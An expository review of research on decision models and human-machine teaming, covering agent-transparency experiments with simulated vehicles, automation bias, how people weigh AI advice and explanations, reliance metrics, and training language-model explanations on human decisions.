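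Structured job assessments give some evidence that adding up scores can predict performance better than overall judgement, even without fitted weights. In a 1982 study by Borman, which Kuncel and colleagues included, assessors scored 47 people on structured interviews and practical exercises. Adding up the scores with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.39 with performance in training, compared with 0.30 for the same assessors' overall judgement. With only 47 people, a difference of 0.09 could easily be chance, and the result is persuasive mainly because the other job samples showed a difference in the same direction.

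These studies are about combining observations, and a decision model also asks people for probabilities and quantities that they cannot observe. The arithmetic shows when splitting up such an estimate should help. Suppose an engineer has to estimate how much fuel a leak will lose, and is typically wrong by a factor of 2 when guessing the total. The engineer could instead estimate the rate of the leak and its duration and multiply them. If each of those estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel. The spread of the error in the product is

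σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two errors on a logarithmic scale and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ at zero, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8, a little better than the direct guess.

The improvement is easy to lose. With three factors instead of two, each as uncertain as before, the typical error returns to a factor of 2. If the engineer is an optimist who underestimates both the rate and the duration, ρ is close to 1 and the error grows to a factor of 2.25, which is worse than guessing. Splitting an estimate therefore helps when the parts are much easier to judge than the whole and a person's mistakes about them are unrelated. Otherwise, it can make the estimate worse.

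In experiments reported in 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found that breaking a quantity into factors improved people's estimates when the quantity was extreme and they were very uncertain about it. For more familiar quantities, it often made the estimates worse. A person who already has a fair idea of the total has little to gain from working it out from several guesses.

Pathfinder is the closest thing to a test inside a real decision model. Nathwani's probabilities improved when he judged each type of cell separately, though he rated the results himself. The case was also favourable because he had seen each type many times and had never had reason to average over them.

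An analyst who is unsure whether splitting an estimate will help can ask for both the total and its parts. Suppose the engineer guesses that the leak will lose 300 kilograms of fuel, but also estimates that it will lose 5 kilograms a minute for 20 minutes, a total of 100 kilograms. The calculated figure is not necessarily more accurate. The machine can point out that to lose 300 kilograms, the leak would have to be three times as fast or last an hour, and the engineer may know at once which of those is possible.

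## Experiments with transparent agents in human-machine teams

In the checks described so far, a person makes a judgement and a machine comments on it. In human-machine teams, where people and automated agents each do part of a shared task, the agent often proposes a plan first, and a person who is busy with other work has to decide quickly whether to accept it. Researchers have mostly studied this by having students supervise simulated drones and convoys, and varying how much of the agent's plan, reasons and predictions appears on the screen. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

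### The SAT model

Most of these experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It builds on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. The model lists what a person needs to know about an agent at each of these stages.

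| SAT level | What the screen shows | Nearest part of a decision model | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and plan | The chosen alternative | The alternatives it rejected |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints on its plan | Utilities, and the evidence behind the probabilities | How much it values each outcome |
| 3 | Predicted results, chance of success and uncertainty | Outcomes and their probabilities | Predictions for the rejected alternatives |

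The three levels of the SAT model correspond only loosely to a decision model. Suppose an agent advised the engine crew and its screen covered all three levels. It might show "continue the burn" as the plan, the light's frequent false alarms and the importance of finishing the burn as the reasons, and an 80% chance of success as the prediction. The crew still could not see that the agent assigned stopping a utility of 70, so they could not work out that its advice would change if the probability of a fault rose above 0.3. Utilities have no level of their own. An agent's priorities may appear at level 2, but usually as words or icons, alongside facts about the world such as "dense fog ahead".

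Level 3 covers both the chance that a plan will fail and doubts about the data behind it. In the engine-burn model, the crew's 20% probability of a fault already accounts for the light's false alarms. If a screen showed that 20% next to a warning that the light was unreliable, some people would discount the 20% a second time.

The SAT model also covers information that a decision model leaves out, such as where a robot is, what it is doing and whether it has detected that its teammates have taken cover. A person supervising a moving robot needs this information even if the robot has clearly chosen the right plan.

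Chen and colleagues did not think every display needed all three levels. A person short of time might need only the plan and its predicted result. They expected extra information to increase workload, because people have to read it, although a display that did some of the calculation for them could offset part of the increase. They also did not expect trust to rise with transparency. If an agent is unreliable, seeing more of its workings should make people trust it less. Many later experiments nevertheless report a rise in trust as if it were a benefit in itself.

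### Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on simulated military missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The display showed the basic plans at the lowest level, added the agent's reasons at the middle level, and added its predictions and their uncertainty at the highest.

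The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Performance, trust and ratings of the display's usability all increased with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the SAT model's developers, later described the experiment. According to the review, participants were best at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they had all three levels. The review also gives an example of how reasons can help. If an agent shows that its plan depends on three constraints, and the person knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters, they can tell the agent to ignore it. If the screen showed only the plan, they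 might not realise it was a poor one.

Mercado and colleagues' design does not show which information helped. Each level included everything in the level below, so no participant saw the predictions without the reasons. The experiment therefore could not test Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a plan and its predicted result might be enough. The highest level also added predictions and uncertainty together, so their effects cannot be separated.

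Stowers and colleagues separated predictions from uncertainty in a follow-up published in 2020, which the 2018 review describes. The lowest condition showed plans and reasons, the next added predictions, and the last added uncertainty. Participants again performed best with the most information and reported no extra workload, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. The researchers had also changed the screen layout. Mercado's version used text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map, while the new version showed most of the information below the map, using text and a sliding bar. The longer response times could have come from the added uncertainty information, the new layout or both.

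An earlier study by Helldin and colleagues found greater drawbacks to transparency. Participants used an automated classifier to identify targets, and the transparent display included the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of their readings. The display helped them classify more targets correctly and increased their trust, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload.

The results may differ from Mercado's because of how much arithmetic was left to the user. Someone who sees a sensor's accuracy has to work out what it implies about the target, as the engine crew would if they saw the light's false-alarm rate without the 0.2 that follows from it. In Mercado's task, the agent had already turned its information into predictions about whole plans. No experiment compared the two kinds of display on the same task, so this explanation is untested. Mercado's experiment found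 no measurable increase, but that does not rule out a small one. All three studies found better performance, and two found slower decisions.

### A robot that displays its predictions

Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) studied a different kind of agent, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The robot chooses its own actions, such as going around an obstacle or seeking cover, and the squad needs to know what it is doing. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a small display. Each participant used four versions of the display, in varying order.

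The simplest version showed the robot's surroundings, its resources, its goal and what it believed its teammates were doing. The second added the main "motivator" behind the robot's current action, such as saving time or resources. This is close to a utility, although the display did not show how much time the robot would give up to save fuel. The third added predictions, including how long the robot would take and what resources it would use. The fourth drew auras around some icons to show how uncertain the robot was about its information.

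The researchers measured situation awareness by asking participants questions about the robot. With the third display, people understood the reasons for the robot's actions better than with the second, and predicted its future state better than with either of the first two. Adding uncertainty did not improve situation awareness further. Trust was also highest with the third display, and fell slightly, but not significantly, when uncertainty was added. Workload did not differ between the displays.

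These effects were modest. Differences between the displays accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust and 6% in how well people understood the robot's reasons. The prediction test also favored the fuller displays, because people who could read the robot's own forecast had an advantage when asked what it would do next. Participants did not have to approve or reject the robot's plans, so the experiment shows that they knew more about the robot, but not that they made better decisions.

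*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports a similar pattern from two experiments based on the SAT model. Trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display included uncertainty. These experiments may overlap with those already described, so they may not be independent confirmation.

How useful information about uncertainty is probably depends on what people have to do with it. Participants in Stowers's experiment chose between plans and performed best when they could see the uncertainty. Participants in Selkowitz's experiment only kept track of the robot, and showing uncertainty as a fuzzy edge around an icon did not help them answer the questions.

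In their 2018 review, the developers proposed extending the SAT model so that people also give information to the agent. The robot already displayed its estimate of what its teammates were doing, so they could notice mistakes. The developers planned to let them correct the robot by changing the priority of its constraints, much as people can already correct a decision model by changing its utilities. Experiments on the SAT model had not yet tested such corrections.

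### RoboLeader: reasons, and then too much of them

RoboLeader is a software agent that manages a team of robots for one person. In earlier experiments it had reduced people's workload, but when it was highly autonomous they tended to follow it without checking, which is called automation bias. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether showing RoboLeader's reasons would prevent this bias.

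Each of the two experiments had 60 participants, recruited through the University of Central Florida, with an average age of about 21. After an hour and a half of training, each participant guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city in three missions of about 30 minutes each. In each mission, RoboLeader suggested six route changes, two of which were wrong. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats, answer questions and read messages from a commander. Some of these messages showed that a danger on the map had cleared and the original route was safe.

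Each participant saw one of three kinds of message. The first contained only the recommendation. The second added a reason, such as "dense fog ahead". The third also included the age of the information, such as one hour or six hours. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original route. In the second experiment, it showed hazards on both routes, and the longer messages also explained how RoboLeader had weighed each one. The table gives the average number of mistakes per person over all three missions.

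| RoboLeader's message | Experiment 1: wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | Experiment 1: right advice rejected (out of 12) | Experiment 2: wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | Experiment 2: right advice rejected (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| With a reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| With a reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

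In the first experiment, people who saw no reasons accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. Showing a short reason cut that share by about two thirds. Reasons helped because a participant who read "dense fog ahead", for example, could remember the commander's message that the fog had lifted. Reasons did not measurably increase workload, on a questionnaire or in eye measurements.

Adding the age of the information brought most of the mistakes back. Wright and colleagues concluded that ambiguous information had encouraged complacency. In a decision model, a report's age matters only because older reports are less likely to be true. The age may have been ambiguous because participants had no rule for turning "six hours" into a probability that the fog was still there, so it gave them another fact to interpret without directly helping them decide.

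However, twelve people in the first experiment got all 18 decisions right, including six in the group that saw the age. The average therefore combines participants who apparently used the extra information well, or at least ignored it successfully, with others who did much worse.

Complacency also probably does not explain every mistake. Wright and colleagues had told participants in the first experiment that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original one. Someone who cared only about the convoy's safety could therefore think carefully about every suggestion and still have no reason to reject it. All three groups received this instruction, so it does not explain the differences between them, but it makes accepting wrong advice an imperfect measure of failing to think.

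The trust ratings support Chen and colleagues' warning. On a scale from 12 to 84, average trust was 54 among people who saw the short reason and 62 among those who also saw its age. The group that made the fewest mistakes trusted RoboLeader least, which was sensible because a third of its suggestions were wrong. The researchers would have chosen the worse of the two displays if they had judged them by trust.

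The second experiment is closer to a test of an explicit decision model, because participants could see both alternatives and how the agent had weighed the evidence for each. The longer messages made no significant difference. People accepted few wrong suggestions even when the agent gave no reasons, presumably because the map already showed them the hazards on both routes, so there was little room to improve on that measure. But they also rejected more than three of the 12 correct suggestions, and explaining the weights did not significantly reduce those mistakes.

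In the experiment with the fuller map, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than in the other experiment but rejected many more right ones, and their total mistakes rose from about 3.2 to 4.7 out of 18. Always accepting the advice would have produced six mistakes. The two experiments involved different people, so this comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment, but it illustrates the general problem that information that helps people find fault with bad advice can also help them find fault with good advice.

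People also responded differently to the same messages. In the second experiment, participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency did worse at choosing routes. Less complacent participants outperformed them when RoboLeader gave reasons. Giving reasons may therefore help complacent people least, although they are the people designers most want to help.

### The average effect of transparency

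van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed research from safety-critical fields. They found that transparency tended to improve performance without increasing mental workload. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in 2023 also supported the view that transparency can help people use automation more accurately.

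Rajabiyazdi, who studied automation transparency at the University of Toronto, was less convinced by the existing narrative reviews, which weigh up studies without combining their numbers. In one meta-analysis, ten studies did not provide enough evidence to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That does not rule out an effect, because ten small experiments with different displays and tasks can easily produce an average too uncertain to distinguish from zero, even if transparency helps in some of them. An average can also hide large differences between displays. In the RoboLeader experiments, a short reason helped, but a slightly longer one mostly did not.

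Later experiments with simulated vehicles have examined when transparency helps. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants agreed or disagreed with automated advice about missions. Higher transparency made them more accurate and faster, and they reported less workload. The researchers also warned participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display, but these warnings did not improve accuracy.

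In another experiment, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice. Transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not make up for the harm done by the shorter deadline. This matters in emergencies such as a failing engine burn, when avoiding mistakes is most important but people have little time to read an explanation.

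*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that a more transparent display did not improve accuracy. Participants who had it checked the automation less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. The researchers counted both changes as benefits. Saving time without losing accuracy is useful, but people who check less often may also miss errors that the display does not reveal, so the same behaviour could be automation bias with a different agent.

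Individual differences appeared again in *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human …* (2025). Transparency improved accuracy for people who scored higher on attention control (the ability to direct and hold their attention), but did not help those who scored lower. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose their level of transparency were no more accurate than people given a fixed level.

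Most of these studies also have a problem that *Deciphering automation transparency* identifies. They add information to a display that already recommends an option, so the recommendation may influence how people interpret the information. People might do better with the same information and no recommendation. For a decision model, this would mean showing the probabilities and leaving the choice to the person, as Pathfinder's designers did for diagnoses.

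### A test with Army aviators

Few of these experiments used professionals. One exception is *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study in which Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,600 flight hours. They concluded that transparent displays increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and recommended that the Army use opaque displays by default. The figures in their own report do not support this reversal of the usual advice.

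The aviators performed four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, setting radio frequencies, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. An automated system could take over some of these tasks when it estimated that the workload was too high. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act. With the opaque display, the aviators saw only switches. In half the sessions the system took over by itself, and in the other half it suggested doing so and left the decision to the aviator. Each aviator completed all four combinations.

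The next table averages the published results across the two ways of handing over a task.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0–100, higher is worse) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Ability to predict what would happen (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

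The aviators did not report a higher workload with the transparent display. The report's conclusion depends mainly on multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, and both were better with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues had put a minus sign in front of the performance scores so that a larger number meant more workload on every measure. On that scale, multitasking scored −0.80 with the transparent display and −0.63 with the opaque one, so workload was lower with the transparent display, although Vogl and colleagues interpret the result as the opposite.

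The situation awareness results have the same problem. The report states that understanding and prediction were both better with opaque displays. The means support this for understanding, but prediction was more than twice as good with the transparent display. Unless the published table is wrong, the results are mixed and give no general reason to hide information from pilots.

The finding about control is more secure. The aviators understood the situation better when they could decide whether to hand over a task, scoring about 0.84 on average, compared with 0.64 when the system took over by itself. They also spent less time watching tasks they had chosen to automate.

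### Errors that participants could find

In both Mercado's and Wright's experiments, when the agent's recommendation was wrong, participants received a commander's message or an intelligence report that showed why. Transparency helped them connect this information to the recommendation. But real agents also fail because their designers left something out, such as the stuck sensor or the shared wiring in the engine-burn example, and people get no message about those failures. The experiments do not test whether displaying an agent's reasons helps people notice that one is missing.

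The agents also made mistakes far more often than would be acceptable in real use. A third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, so participants were often reminded to stay alert. If it made six suggestions per half-hour mission and only one in a hundred was wrong, a person would see one error in about eight hours of work. People tend to stop checking a system that has long been reliable, and after several months they might no longer read the short reasons that worked well in an afternoon's experiment.

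Experts might respond differently from novices, but it is hard to guess how. An experienced convoy commander might see that a six-hour-old report of fog was worthless, which would remove the ambiguity that seemed to trouble the students in Wright's experiment. The commander might also have firmer habits and less patience with explanations. Participants in these experiments faced no real danger, and the simulation paused while they decided whether to accept RoboLeader's advice. Vogl and colleagues tested experienced aviators, but on four desktop tasks that resemble only parts of flying.

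Two US military programmes deal more directly with the components of a decision. The Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) divide battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons in a fight, into separate decisions, such as which weapon to use against which target. Crews and software developers then work on one decision at a time. The experiments have concentrated on how quickly software produces options, how many it produces and whether they are workable. A longer list of options could help with the problem of missing alternatives, but it also gives the crew more to evaluate, and the software's speed does not show whether they understand why one option ranks above another.

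DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with utilities, which none of the SAT model's levels covers. It studies decisions on which experts disagree, such as which casualty to treat first when there are too few medics. In the RoboLeader experiments, researchers could count correct answers because they had decided in advance which route was right, but triage often has no such answer. In the Moment researchers instead describe human decision makers by attributes that affect their choices, build agents with matching attributes, and study whether people are more willing to delegate to an agent whose priorities resemble those of someone they trust. A medic might reasonably prefer such an agent, but would still need to know how well it estimated each casualty's chance of survival.

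## How people use a machine's recommendations, confidence and explanations

A radiologist reading an X-ray, a buyer pricing an apartment and a reader wondering whether a news story is true face the same problem when a computer offers them an answer. They must decide how much weight to give it and how much to give their own opinion. Because these people are not also guiding a convoy, as participants in the SAT experiments were, researchers can compare their decisions with those an ideal judge would make from the same information.

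### How far an ideal judge would defer

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia before anyone reads the X-ray. A doctor and a machine each read it and put the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two estimates came from entirely separate evidence, an ideal judge would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. If both came from exactly the same evidence, the machine's agreement would add nothing and the probability would stay at 80%.

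Most real cases fall in between, and *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives the weights for them. Let ℓ_H and ℓ_A be the logarithms of the odds that the human's and the AI's evidence support, and let λ measure how much the two overlap, with 0 meaning not at all. Starting from even odds, the judge's final log odds are

ℓ = w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A

w_H = (τ_H − τ_A λ) / (τ_H − τ_A λ²)

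w_A = τ_H (1 − λ) / (τ_H − τ_A λ²)

where τ is the precision of each signal, which is higher when the signal is less noisy. If the doctor and the machine are equally precise, both weights are 1/(1 + λ). With λ at 0.5, each opinion gets two-thirds of its full weight, and two opinions of 80% combine to make 86%. If the machine is twice as precise as the doctor and λ is still 0.5, the doctor's weight is zero. The machine's signal then already contains everything useful in the doctor's, and an ideal judge would simply adopt its answer.

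When the doctor's and the machine's estimates are both 80%, a doctor who ignores the overlap in their evidence gives both full weight and arrives at 94%, however much evidence they share. This double counting, which Amin and colleagues modelled, is called correlation neglect. A doctor may also discount the machine out of distrust. The two mistakes can cancel out when the estimates agree, but not when they disagree, which is when the advice matters most. Suppose the doctor ignores an overlap of 0.5 but gives the machine only a third of its full weight. If both estimates are 80%, the doctor arrives at 86%, which is correct. If the machine's estimate is 20% and the doctor's is still 80%, an ideal judge would arrive at 50%, but this doctor arrives at 72%.

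Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. On average, seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but seeing contextual information that the AI lacked did.

People judging news stories also gave a machine too little weight. In the experiment reported in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), the AI was accurate enough that fully calibrated users would have adopted its answer every time. Participants who formed their own impression first gave the AI's prediction about half as much weight as that impression (0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67).

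Even so, the AI's mistakes made groups less accurate. When its prediction was wrong, the consensus was right well under half the time, compared with about 54% in groups without AI. Participants could see their peers' judgements, and everyone judging a story received the same prediction, so its errors did not cancel out across the group as people's separate mistakes tend to.

### A model with its workings in view

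People might weigh advice better if they could see how the machine arrived at it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple model. The model added up weighted features, including $350,000 for each bathroom. It used two or eight features, and only some participants saw the weights, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

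In the first experiment, participants who saw a model with two visible weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not, even though they could see that the bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars. The mistake resembles a missing dependence in an influence diagram, which a reader can in principle notice, but most of these participants were probably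 busy with the arithmetic.

The later experiments support that explanation. The second repeated the result with prices typical of the whole country. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that certain apartments had unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much information to process. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights also made the worst price estimates for ordinary apartments.

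The evidence about errors comes from members of the public judging only two unusual apartments, which the first experiments always showed last. An estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms at once. But the experiments show that a person can understand a model well enough to predict its answers and still miss an error.

### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier experiments had found that people became more accurate when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI alone had usually been more accurate in these experiments than people were with or without its help. An explanation could therefore improve results just by making people agree with the AI more often.

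To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

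On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either, at 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, these explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with little overall effect. On book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to people.

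Bansal and colleagues also showed people an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They had to find the right answer themselves to benefit from doubting a recommendation. Explanations written by a person did not help significantly either.

A confidence figure resembles a probability in a decision model and is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right. The raw figures for the reviews did not match, so the researchers corrected them using separate data before the experiment. Even when the figure for a case is accurate, people still have to judge whether they are more likely than the AI to be right.

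### Following the machine too often, or in the wrong cases

These experiments seem to show that people trust machines both too much and too little. If a person does worse with an AI's advice than the AI does alone, they must sometimes have rejected good advice. Yet when researchers count the mistakes, they often find that people lost accuracy mostly by accepting bad advice, which looks like automation bias. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance causes the confusion.

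That definition makes the quality of a decision depend on whether the advice turns out to be right, which nobody knows when they have to choose. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal judge who knows how likely the person and the machine each are to be right in a given case, but does not know the answer.

Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree about 100 patients, and in each case one of them is right. In 50 cases the image is clear, and the machine is right in 45 of them. In the other 50, earlier surgery makes the image hard for the machine to read, and the machine is right in 15.

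| How the diagnosis is chosen | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always take the doctor's answer | 40 |
| Always take the machine's answer | 60 |
| Ideal judge: take the machine's answer only for clear images | 80 |
| Best result possible when taking the machine's answer 70 times | 72 |
| Take the machine's answer 70 times, regardless of the image | 54 |

The ideal judge accepts five wrong answers from the machine and rejects 15 right ones. Under the usual definition, those would be 20 failures of reliance, although nobody could have done better with the same information.

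Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they take the machine's answer. They then divide the loss in accuracy (or, more generally, in utility) into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − R_m) / (R − R_0)

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / (R − R_0)

R is the ideal judge's score, R_0 is the better of the two scores from always choosing the same side, R_m is the best possible score at the person's reliance level, and B is the person's actual score. If the doctor in the example follows the machine 70 times regardless of the image, the reliance loss is (80 − 72) / 20 = 0.4, and the discrimination loss is (72 − 54) / 20 = 0.9. If the doctor followed the machine only 50 times, still regardless of the image, the number of correct diagnoses would fall from 54 to 50. Learning to recognise the difficult images would raise it to 72 at the same reliance level,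 and the doctor could then gain the remaining eight correct diagnoses by following the machine less often.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the logic questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They found that participants working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Participants followed the AI slightly too often, which accounted for very little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped them little, because they needed help recognising the questions it tended to get wrong.

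The reanalysis of another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, showed why some studies cannot find a benefit from combining people with AI. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal judge would have gained little from the participants' opinions. Even so, telling participants how accurate the AI was reduced their discrimination loss more than highlighting the words the AI had based its predictions on.

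The ideal score is hard to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper limit that treats the observed answers as if the judge could have predicted them, which overstates the gains that anyone could have achieved. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

### Making people think first

If people accept bad advice because they don't examine it, a designer can make them think about the problem before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and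 some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Participants who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People who immediately saw the AI's suggestion adopted it 64% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 48% for people who had to think first. Making people think first therefore reduced automation bias, but they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI.

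Over all the meals, the designs that made people think first made almost no difference to accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss offset most of the gain on meals where it was wrong. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people reacted in the same way, making them think first would lower their overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. That might still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

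When the AI was wrong, people did better with the designs they trusted and liked less. Buçinca and colleagues also reported that when participants had to choose both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement, the designs mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. For the choice of which ingredient to remove alone, people who dislike mental effort improved almost as much.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

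Developers usually train language models to give answers that are correct or that people like, but neither goal ensures that an explanation will help someone make a decision. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model directly to write explanations that help people decide. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The explanations were lists of hints beginning "Look for", with no verdict.

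The training had three stages:

1. Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers, who saw posts with hints from leading language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.
2. They used these judgements to build a simulator that predicts how likely a person is to answer "AI" after seeing a particular post and set of hints.
3. A language model, Qwen 3.6, wrote eight sets of hints for each new post. The simulator scored each set by the logarithm of the probability that a person would answer correctly, and the training made high-scoring hints more likely.

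The quantity they wanted to maximise is

Σ over a of P(a | x, e) × U(a, y)

averaged over many posts, where x is the post, e the explanation, a the person's answer, y the truth and U the utility. This has the same form as Horvitz and Barry's expected value of displayed information, but Shu and colleagues learned their model of the user from thousands of recorded decisions.

In an experiment with 1,277 participants, people who saw the trained hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the post. The best alternative, which used a language model's simulated decisions in place of human ones, scored 55.2%, and hints trained to match people's stated preferences did no better. The language model was a poor substitute for people, because when it acted as a participant it scored 76.4% with hints that left real people close to chance. On a second task, identifying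 a US politician's party from a speech, the trained hints raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%.

This is a clear improvement over earlier explanations, but the hints may work partly as disguised recommendations. On posts written by AI, 81% of the trained explanations pointed to features that suggest AI authorship, compared with under 40% for the other methods. A reader who always followed the hints would have been right on about 81% of these posts, while the participants were right on 61%. The experiment had no group that saw only a verdict with a confidence figure, so it does not show that the hints were more useful than a recommendation.

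The method's effect also depends on who chooses the reward. If a company rewarded the answer it wanted people to give instead of the correct one, the same training would produce explanations that steer people towards that answer.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) argued that most explanations fail because they accompany a recommendation and justify it. They may also show why other answers are wrong, but they offer little help to someone who wants to explore one. Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which shows evidence for and against each option and usually leaves out the recommendation. Like the critiquing systems described earlier, it responds to the person's own ideas, but it also helps before the person has made a mistake.

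Miller's example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most plausible of seven possible diagnoses without indicating which is most likely. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the program lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before choosing.

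Evaluative AI resembles a decision model without the final calculation. The evidence for and against a diagnosis corresponds to the probabilities that link a disease to its findings, and the doctor combines it. This gives the doctor more control, but research suggests that people combine information badly. Pathfinder combined the evidence itself. Miller acknowledged that evaluative AI does not help people work out how much they value each outcome, so it also leaves out utilities.

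Miller's paper proposes evaluative AI but does not test it in an experiment. When he asked an audience to choose between a friend who announces the answer and one who gives feedback on their ideas, only three of more than 100 people preferred the first. This is weak evidence that evaluative AI helps, since Buçinca and colleagues found that people's preferences can be a poor guide to which design helps them. The closest tests described here are also inconclusive. Bansal and colleagues showed people arguments for two answers along with a recommendation, and accuracy did not improve. Shu and colleagues gave people hints without a recommendation, and accuracy improved, but the hints mostly favored one answer.

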